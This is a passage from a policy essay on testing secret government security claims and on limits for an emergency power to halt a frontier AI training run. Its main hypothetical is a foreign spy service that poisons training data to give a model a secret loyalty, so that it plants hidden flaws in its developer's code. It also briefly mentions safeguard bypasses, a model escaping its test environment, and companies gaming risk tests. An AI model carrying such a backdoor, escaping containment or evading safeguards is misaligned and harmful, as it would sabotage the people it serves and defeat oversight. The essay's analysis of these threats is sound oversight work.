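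Aldisert did not decide that these details were sensitive. The families had to prove fraud, which they could not do if the statements had any reasonable truthful meaning. According to the political scientist Louis Fisher, newspapers had reported on the secret equipment the day after the crash. A trial judge who had read the report in 1950 could have removed the squadron's name and the altitude and given the widows the rest.

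In the other case, *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, a US-born citizen, for remaining in an area from which the army had excluded everyone of Japanese ancestry. The government argued that the exclusion was a military necessity, relying on a report by General John DeWitt, who alleged that people on the West Coast had been signalling to enemy ships and sending illegal radio messages. Justice Department lawyers checked with the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, and found that neither allegation was true. They drafted a footnote to warn the Court, but the War Department objected, and the final brief did not mention the conflicting evidence.

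The War Department had also altered DeWitt's report, according to the Densho Encyclopedia entry *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942*. DeWitt wrote in the original, printed in April 1943, that nobody could reliably identify disloyal people and that lack of time was not the reason. This contradicted the government's argument that there had been no time for individual hearings. Officials rewrote the passage and burned the original copies, but missed one of the ten. Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for a government commission, noticed it on a desk at the National Archives in autumn 1982.

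In *Korematsu v. U.S.* (1984), Judge Marilyn Patel set aside Korematsu's conviction, which the Supreme Court had upheld 40 years earlier, because the courts had seen only a "selective record". She added that nobody could determine whether a fuller record would have changed the Supreme Court's decision.

### A judge reading the evidence in private

Officials can give secret evidence to a judge who reads it without showing it to the other side. The judge can check whether the documents support what officials claim, whether officials considered milder measures, and whether the documents contain secrets at all. Such a review would probably have settled the dispute over the B-29 report.

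A judge can also challenge a secret justification. In 1996 Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court to hear deportation cases that rely on secret evidence. The government brought its first case there in July 2026. Sneed (2026) reports in *Trump has activated a secretive court for deporting ‘alien terrorists’* that the government's initial arguments did not persuade the judge, who demanded more information.

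Private reading would have been less useful in Korematsu's case, because a judge who saw only DeWitt's report would have found that it supported the government. Officials should therefore have to include any evidence they know of that contradicts their claim, but a judge working alone may not notice when they leave it out. A judge may also lack the expertise to tell whether code written by an AI model is a working attack or only looks like one.

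### Security-cleared advocates

In Britain, the Justice and Security Act 2013 lets civil courts use a "closed material procedure", in which the judge considers secret evidence without the government's opponent or the opponent's lawyers in the room. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the excluded party's interests and can question officials, look for gaps in the evidence and argue that some of it should be disclosed.

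After reading the secret material, however, the advocate generally cannot discuss it with the client, who may be the only person able to explain a suspicious meeting or payment. A party can lose a case without any idea why, as a special advocate explains in the UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023).

Courts use the procedure only occasionally. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) records 13 applications in the year to June 2025, 12 of them from ministers. Courts approved the procedure in 16 cases that year, some from earlier applications, and issued five closed and six open judgments on the substance of cases. The report's case list includes challenges by the chipmaker Nexperia and the investment group LetterOne to orders under a 2021 law on investment and national security. An AI developer could face a similar procedure if it challenged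 such an order.

There is some evidence that closed material changes the outcome of cases. In the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former High Court judge, found that the government had won some and lost some cases that would otherwise have been hard or impossible to try. For example, Campaign Against Arms Trade won an appeal over British exports of military equipment to Saudi Arabia. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly, and the campaigners could overcome this presumption only because the judges saw closed material.

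That case does not show how much the advocates contributed, since the judges might have reached the same result by reading the documents themselves. Many damages claims also settled on confidential terms, so nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the secret evidence weakened the government's position.

The system also depends on lawyers willing to do the work. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, refused new appointments in April 2024 because the government had not fixed the system's defects. The government answered Ouseley's review the following month, but the Law Gazette reported that this did little to satisfy the advocates. Ouseley found that nobody had used the official library of closed judgments, which had no searchable database. An advocate might therefore not know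 how an earlier judge had treated the same kind of evidence.

The outside lawyers who help America's surveillance court advise the judges and do not represent the person under surveillance. One of them warned about vetting at the border, and limits followed. This shows that these lawyers can change a result, but not how often they do. The removal court comes closer to the British system because a lawyer for the person facing deportation can see the classified evidence, though only in some cases, as Vladeck explains in *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court*.

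### Audits of raw logs

An inspector general can check what officials did without relying on their summary. The most useful records are raw logs, which a computer system creates automatically each time someone uses it. The inspector should choose which entries to examine, because the agency could leave out embarrassing ones.

A fairly small random sample can reveal a common problem. If 1% of a system's recorded uses break the rules, an inspector who examines 300 of them at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one violation. But the inspector cannot find a use that the system did not record, as happened with the FBI's filters.

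Comparing an agency's log with an AI developer's can reveal missing records. If the agency's log shows 40 requests to the developer and the developer's shows 55, at least 15 are missing from the agency's. The comparison can't reveal requests that both organisations have agreed to hide. Logs can show that an agency searched for a particular person, or that a model gave a particular answer, but they seldom show whether the person was dangerous or the answer was correct.

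### Release after a set delay

A law could require officials to publish their evidence after, say, ten years unless a judge agreed that releasing it would still be dangerous. Historians, engineers and the people affected could then test every part of the justification. The Justice Department's internal memos from 1944 were especially revealing because their writers had not expected the public to read them.

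Publication comes too late to help a company that has already gone bankrupt, or to undo an attack that a mistaken order allowed. It is mainly useful as a deterrent, since officials may be more careful if they expect to be found out during their careers. Deterrence requires a deadline that officials cannot ignore, and the surveillance-court ruling on filtering tools is already overdue for release. Officials can also destroy the evidence before it is published, as the War Department tried to do.

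Ouseley opposed publishing closed judgments even after the danger had passed. He feared that parties would try to reopen their cases, and doubted that publication would be worth the work of deciding what to release. Courts need to end disputes eventually, but Korematsu could clear his name only because his case could be reopened. A legislature could limit reopening to cases in which officials had withheld important evidence.

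### Repeating a dangerous result

If officials say that an AI model can do something dangerous, someone else can try to make it do the same thing. This is seldom possible with other secret claims, because nobody can rerun a conversation between two spies. The claim behind the June 2026 order, that people could bypass Fable's safeguards to find software flaws and write attacks, was one that a second team could have tested. Such a test might work like this:

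1. The agency records the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools it could use, the safeguards that were switched on, and what counted as success.
2. A second team with security clearance repeats the test on the same version. It could come from another government's institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, or from an independent evaluator.
3. The team tries the same prompts on other models that attackers could use, and on the original model after its developer has repaired the safeguard.
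4. It publishes whether the result held up and keeps the prompts secret.

Repeating the test on the same model checks the facts. Running it on other models helps show how much the original model adds to the threat, and running it on the repaired version shows whether a milder measure than a ban would have worked.

The second team has to repeat the test enough times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a bypass works on 5% of attempts, a team that tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing it fail every time, and might wrongly conclude that officials had made the danger up. With 90 attempts, that chance falls to about 1%. A bypass that rarely works can still be useful to an attacker who can try it thousands of times.

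The second team may also repeat the first team's mistake, for instance by counting code that looks like an attack but does not run, so it should score the results independently. It also needs to be free to disagree, which is difficult if it depends on the agency for its clearances or on the developer for its income. No test of a model can show whether a foreign group has stolen it or intends to use it.

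### Fixing the evidence in advance

An agency can prove that it has not changed its evidence since the day it acted, without showing the evidence to anyone that day. It does this with a cryptographic commitment, a number that it publishes now and explains later:

1. On the day of its decision, the agency puts its evidence into one file. A program turns the file into a number, *D*, which will almost certainly be different if anyone changes even a comma.
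2. The agency chooses a secret random number, *r*, and combines it with *D* to produce the commitment.
3. It posts the commitment on a public ledger, a dated list to which people can add entries but from which nobody can remove them.
4. Years later it releases the file and *r*, either to the public or only to a judge. Anyone who has them can repeat the calculation and see whether it produces the number on the ledger.

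Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system of this kind for secret court orders that make technology companies hand over customers' data. Judge Stephen Smith, who inspired the project, had found that courts often forget about sealed orders, so secrecy meant to be temporary becomes permanent. In their design, the judge who issues an order also posts the date its secrecy ends, so the public knows when to ask for it.

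The Pedersen commitment, one such method, can be illustrated with small numbers. The agency multiplies 2 to the power *D* by 3 to the power *r*, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder. If *D* is 4 and *r* is 3, the product is 16 × 27 = 432 and the remainder is 18. If *D* is 7 and *r* is 4, the product is 128 × 81 = 10,368 and the remainder is also 18. Someone who sees only the 18 cannot tell which *D* the agency started with, even with unlimited computing power.

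With numbers this small, a dishonest agency could commit to 4 and later claim it had committed to 7. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair that gives the same result.

If the War Department had posted a commitment to DeWitt's original report in April 1943, the rewritten version would not have matched it. Burning the copies of the original would have left a commitment that nobody could open, so the public would have known that something was missing. A commitment can also show whether officials wrote down their reasons before they acted. Hegseth announced the label on Anthropic three days before the date on Michael's memo. If the ledger had held no commitment on the day of the announcement, that would have been obvious without a lawsuit.

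But a commitment does not make the evidence true or complete. The War Department could have committed to DeWitt's report and left out the findings that contradicted it. An agency could also commit to several conflicting files and later open only the one that made it look best, so the law would have to require it to open them all. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure entries on a ledger match real events. They rely partly on agencies and companies to report each other, and on judges to check the ledger when data is used as evidence in court. Secret intelligence may never reach a court, so judges would often have no chance to make that check.

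### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a judge secretly lets the police obtain the messages of one email account, and the police then send a request to the email provider. The judge and the police each post a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of their document without revealing them. The police also post a proof that the order and the request name the same address. Anyone can check the proof without learning the address. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, the police can prove only that it matches one of the orders issued that month.

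Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* had already proposed using cryptography to hold officials to secret laws. The later system was still a proof of concept in 2018, when MIT News reported that its designers were exploring a prototype with federal judges.

An agency that tests AI models could use the same idea. It might commit to a secret set of test questions and a model's marked answers, then prove that the score was above a published danger threshold. Outsiders would know that officials had added up the marks correctly and applied the same threshold to every developer, but not whether the questions measured anything dangerous or the marking was right. Proofs based on intelligence have the same weakness. If an informer falsely reports that hackers have stolen a model, an agency can still produce a valid proof that it followed its rules for acting on such reports.

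Frankle and colleagues also show how courts could publish totals without revealing individual cases. Each judge splits the number of orders they have issued into 12 random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts. The appeals courts' computers then calculate the national total together without revealing any judge's figure. The public could learn, for example, that secret orders to AI developers had risen from three a year to 300, and ask why, without learning who had received one.

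### Sources who would be in danger

Disclosing some evidence could get a source killed. Suppose a foreign official tells the CIA that their government has stolen an American model, and only three people in that government know about the theft. Almost any detail could expose the source. The Supreme Court warned in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), in a passage Aldisert quotes, that foreign intelligence services are skilled at deducing sources from "seemingly unimportant details". A judge may not realise which details are important, and every additional reader could leak them.

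Protecting the source is a good reason not to publish the report, perhaps for as long as the source is alive, but a weaker reason to keep it from a judge. Analysts, their supervisors, agency lawyers and political officials may already have read it, and a judge and one cleared advocate would add two more readers. The judge and advocate could usually read it with the source's name and position removed. Even the date of a commitment might reveal something, but an agency could post one every day, whether or not it had made a decision, so that outsiders could not tell which were real.

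Only part of the justification depends on the source. The CIA's informant may be the only evidence of the theft, but engineers can measure the stolen model's capabilities without knowing the informant exists. A judge can ask how a ban on foreign customers would help once a foreign government has the weights. Officials should have to say which parts of their case depend on the source, instead of keeping all of it secret.

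The informant may still be wrong. A judge reviewing the claim in private can ask whether the informant's earlier reports turned out to be true and whether other evidence supports this one, but cannot question the informant. The judge can therefore establish that officials had good grounds for believing the claim, but not that it is true.

If officials will not show the evidence even to a judge, the law can hold the refusal against them in court. The trial court in the B-29 case did this when it treated the government's negligence as proven. Under the British procedure, if a fair trial requires disclosure and the government still refuses, it must make a suitable concession or give up the case. This works well when only money is at stake. But if the government had to give up an order that was keeping a dangerous model off the market, the public could be harmed, so it is more important in such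 cases that a judge can read the evidence privately.

The table sets each method against the four claims in a security justification.

| Method | The facts are true | They show a threat | Nothing milder would do | The stated reason is the real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading in private | Partly, if the file is complete | Partly, if the judge understands the evidence | Yes, if officials recorded the alternatives | Sometimes, from internal messages |
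| Cleared advocate | Better than a judge alone, but without the client's help | Better than a judge alone | Yes, by proposing alternatives | Sometimes, by questioning officials |
| Audit of raw logs | Yes, for recorded actions | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, from the order of events |
| Release after a delay | Yes, if the records survive | Yes, but years late | Yes, but years late | Often, from internal memos |
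| Repeating a test | Yes, for what a model can do | Partly, by comparing other models | Partly, by testing a repaired safeguard | No |
| Commitment | No, only that the file has not changed | No | No | Partly, by showing whether the reasons came first |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only that a calculation was correct | Only that a score passed a set threshold | No | No |

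## What limits could be written into a power to stop an AI system

Suppose a US developer is training a frontier model and plans, in ten days, to let the half-trained model start writing code for the company's own systems. A US intelligence agency's source inside a foreign spy service reports that the service has planted training data that will give the model a secret loyalty. Officials want to halt the training run within days.

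If the source is right, the model could plant hidden flaws in the company's systems before anyone knows to look. But the source may be wrong, and the government would then have stopped the company's most valuable project because of a report the company may never see. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can restart from the latest one. A short halt therefore delays training and leaves computers idle, but doesn't erase the work already done.

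### Existing and proposed powers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposes a general pause but wants Congress to regulate frontier companies. Under his proposal, regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. They could also stop models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Amodei gives no figures for these thresholds, which a qualified agency, such as the Commerce Department's testing centre, would set. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except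 for safety work.

The European Commission already has a power of this kind over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably couldn't stop a training run, though it could try to keep the finished model out of Europe.

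US aviation law lets the government act first and defend its decision afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend the certificate that a pilot, an airline or a manufacturer needs to operate. An appeal normally puts the suspension on hold, but if the FAA declares an emergency, the suspension takes effect at once. Under section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code, the holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the appeal within 60 days.

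### What officials must show

A power with a vague trigger can be used against almost any model, but a narrow trigger may exclude the case that worries officials. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests, as one option, allowing an agency to act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. The violations include missing safety reports, an evaluator who lacked independence or access, and an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe.

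This would make it harder for officials to invent a danger in order to punish a critic. But they also could not act on the source's report, because a tip from a spy is not on the list. They would first have to persuade an independent evaluator to look for the tampering, and the evaluator might need a security clearance to learn what to look for.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, fits the case better. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk"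 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), which gives a judge little guidance on how soon or how likely the catastrophe must be. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, but the government could act only on large events.

Congress could make the trigger more precise by requiring credible evidence of a specific event, such as tampering with training data, theft of the weights or a model's escape from its test environment. Officials would also have to show that serious harm could occur before the ordinary process finished. The source's report would meet both conditions, but a general fear that the next model might be too capable would not.

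The amount of evidence officials need should depend on how long they want the halt to last. Suppose a source reports that a model in training has a secret loyalty, which would do $10 billion of damage if nobody stopped the run, and that a halt costs the developer $5 million a day. A two-week halt costs $70 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance that the source is right exceeds 0.7%. A year-long halt costs about $1.8 billion, so the chance would have to exceed 18%. The figures are invented, but they show why a single credible source might justify a two-week halt but not a year-long one.

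Engineers can test part of the source's report by searching the training data for the planted material. An order should therefore specify what the developer and the government will examine during the halt. Without such a plan, officials could learn nothing in the two weeks.

### Who decides and what they may stop

The intelligence agency should not make the decision alone, because it would be judging its own source. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July 2026, would give the decision to the Department of Homeland Security, which would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Consultation adds expertise, but the Homeland Security Secretary and both officials consulted answer to the same president.

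Amodei's preference for a qualified agency has a similar weakness, since the White House has sought informal reports from the Commerce Department's testing centre. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator and does nothing to constrain the officials who would hold the power to stop a system. The objection applies more to Amodei's essay than to Anthropic's framework, which suggests requiring the agency to sue rather than impose penalties itself.

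Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that under the draft bill the company showed to lawmakers, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a dangerous model and support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. He compared this to how urgent workplace hazards are handled. The US Labor Secretary can ask a judge to stop imminently dangerous work, and the judge can grant a temporary order before hearing from the employer, but such an order lasts five days at most.

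In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the comparison, arguing that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants officials to stop the model first and argue in court later. He also worries that an evaluator chosen by the developer would be the government's only source of information from inside the company. In the hard case, the government has another source, but nobody at the company can question that person.

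Whoever decides should be able to stop only the activities that the evidence concerns. In this case, those activities are training the suspect model and using its checkpoints internally. The company's other models could stay available, and its safety staff could keep testing the suspect one. The order should forbid the company from deleting the checkpoints or training data, which may be the only evidence of the tampering.

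A power to stop an AI system should not also let officials take the model's weights or order the company to retrain it. Otherwise, an official who planned to misuse the model could cite a danger to get a copy of it or have it retrained for that purpose.

### How long a halt may last

Even a temporary halt can cause a developer to fall behind close competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic chose this delay and was not responding to an incident. A company would find it harder to accept a six-week halt that was imposed on it while its rivals kept training.

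A first order could expire after 14 days unless officials showed what they had learned. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that the source is right, and each two-week search has an 80% chance of finding tampering if there is any. If the first search finds nothing, the chance that the source is right falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 4.8%. It falls to about 1% after a second search that finds nothing, and about 0.2% after a third. With the costs assumed earlier, officials could defend a second and a third halt but not a fourth.

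This works only if each search uses a new method, because repeating a search would miss the same tampering. The arithmetic also becomes less useful as the feared harm grows. If officials put the damage at $10 trillion, even a one-in-100,000 chance that the source was right would justify two more weeks. A law based only on comparing costs and benefits could therefore let officials extend a halt almost indefinitely by describing a worse catastrophe. The law also needs a limit that does not depend on their estimates, such as requiring new evidence for every renewal or approval by a larger majority of Congress each time, as Ackerman proposed for emergencies.

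Aviation law has no such limit. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and the grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA used a separate emergency power. Airlines can challenge orders made under it in a federal appeals court, but not through the five-day review. Few people would have wanted the planes to fly again after 14 days just because an order had expired. But in that case investigators had two wrecks to study, and Boeing had a known fault to fix. Officials who have only an informant's word should have to return with stronger evidence to keep an AI system stopped.

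### Review and compensation

The safety board's five-day review is valuable because it is narrow. The board decides only whether the situation is urgent enough for the suspension to apply during the appeal, not whether the airline broke the rules. In the AI case, a judge could decide within five days whether the source's report was credible and whether waiting would be dangerous. A fuller review, with a cleared advocate and technical experts, could follow within 60 days.

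The European process is slower. A provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Neither the EU nor the United States generally compensates a company just because officials turned out to be wrong. The EU must pay for damage its institutions cause only if they committed a sufficiently serious breach of the law. In the United States, people and small businesses that win an aviation appeal can recover legal fees if the FAA's position was not substantially justified, but a frontier developer would be far too large to qualify.

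There is a good case for paying the developer's direct costs even if officials acted reasonably. The public benefits from a precautionary halt, so it should share the cost. A company that expects compensation also has less reason to hide a worrying result. But officials might hesitate to stop a dangerous run if a mistake would cost their agency $70 million. Congress could reduce that problem by paying from a separate fund. The fund could cover idle computers and staff, but not the lost lead over competitors, which nobody could price reliably. It could also refuse to pay a developer that had concealed evidence.

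| | Amodei's plan, with options from Anthropic's framework | EU AI Act | US aviation law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power | An unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold passed without matching safety | A breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk | An emergency that requires immediate action for air safety |
| What evidence is needed | Risk assessments and independent tests | Company documents and official evaluations | The FAA's findings, which the board can test |
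| Who decides | A qualified agency, or a court at its request | The European Commission | The FAA |
| How much officials can stop | Release, training or internal use | Availability in the EU, but not training before release | A certificate holder's operations |
| For how long | Provisional orders could lapse unless a court upheld them | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, but an appeal takes at most 60 days |
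| Who reviews and who pays for error | A court, on a fast track; no compensation listed | EU courts; damages only for a serious breach | The safety board within days, then a court; legal fees for small parties only |

### Objections

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him arguing that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses build. In August he had called a related proposal for pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports his prediction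 that the delays would help China win.

Sacks is right that regular audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Amodei answers this by limiting his plan to frontier companies, but that also exempts small models that people can download and modify, which worry safety advocates too. Sacks's complaint about queues is strongest against mandatory testing before every release. An emergency power to halt a run creates no queue and costs a company very little until officials use it.

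A company could still try to use an emergency power against a rival by giving officials an alarming report. Officials should therefore state in their written reasons who supplied the warning and what that source stood to gain. They should also have to apply the same test to any other developer whose model presents the same danger, as Anthropic's framework suggests.

Review may also come too late to help the company. A developer that wins its appeal after 60 days cannot recover the lead it has lost, and the five-day review only partly solves this because a judge may wrongly side with the government. A late ruling can still decide who pays and prevent officials from using the same weak evidence again, but only if the law lets the court finish the case after the order ends. Otherwise officials could avoid a ruling by lifting a doubtful order just before the judge decides.

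Others fear that limits would make the power useless. Cimino accepts that the bar cannot be so high that the government never uses the power when needed. Mowshowitz thinks the draft bill sets it too high by requiring a court's permission first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also doubts that risk assessments and tests will restrain a company that wants to game them. His concern about delay is a good argument against requiring a full hearing before a halt, but not against holding one afterwards. If officials cannot justify the order to a judge who has seen the secret evidence, they should not be able to renew it.

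The most basic objection is that no government should have such a power. An opinion piece, Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), says officials should not dictate how fast developers work. It notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, when Amodei was its research director, and that the model now looks primitive. Failed predictions are a reason to demand evidence each time, but they have little bearing on the planted data in this case, which engineers could look for.

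Refusing to create a limited power would also leave officials with the broader ones they already have. When the Commerce Department lifted its June order against Anthropic, it reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Someone who opposes any power to stop AI would therefore have to support narrowing the existing export-control law as well.

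Supporters of a limited power face the same problem. Cimino said the draft bill would not replace the government's national-security authorities or export controls. If so, officials who disliked the new law's deadlines and reviews could send another export letter instead. To prevent that, Congress would need to make the new procedure the only way to stop a US developer from training or using a model in the United States, and leave export controls for real transfers abroad.

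Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a ban, officials would not have to decide when to halt a lawful project, but they would still have to decide whether a particular model was too powerful, often before its training had finished. They would therefore need much the same rules about evidence and review.

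### Which limits cost time

In the hard case, officials have ten days before the company starts using the model internally. Most of the limits discussed here would barely delay them. An official can write down the reasons in an hour or two and post a cryptographic commitment to the file. A 14-day expiry and a review after the order would not delay the start of the halt. An order limited to one model may even be quicker to draft.

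These limits take up officials' time after a halt begins. Lawyers have to prepare for the review while analysts are still investigating, and an automatic expiry could end a justified halt if officials missed the deadline. To prevent this, the law could let a judge grant one extension of a few days.

Approval in advance can take much longer, depending on who must give it. A judge on call might read the source's report in private and approve a halt within a day. Giving the developer ten working days to respond would delay a halt by two weeks, and the model would already be writing code by then. An independent evaluation could take as long, and a vote in Congress could take even longer if members were in recess. US surveillance law has a compromise for emergencies. The Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to the surveillance court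 within seven days.

Requiring approval in advance can prevent a wrongful halt altogether, which later review cannot do. It is worth the delay when waiting is safe or when the step would be hard to reverse. Officials could halt the suspect run on their own authority for 14 days, but they should need a judge's permission before extending the halt, making the company destroy its checkpoints, or shutting down a model that hospitals and power companies already rely on, unless waiting for a judge would put lives at risk.
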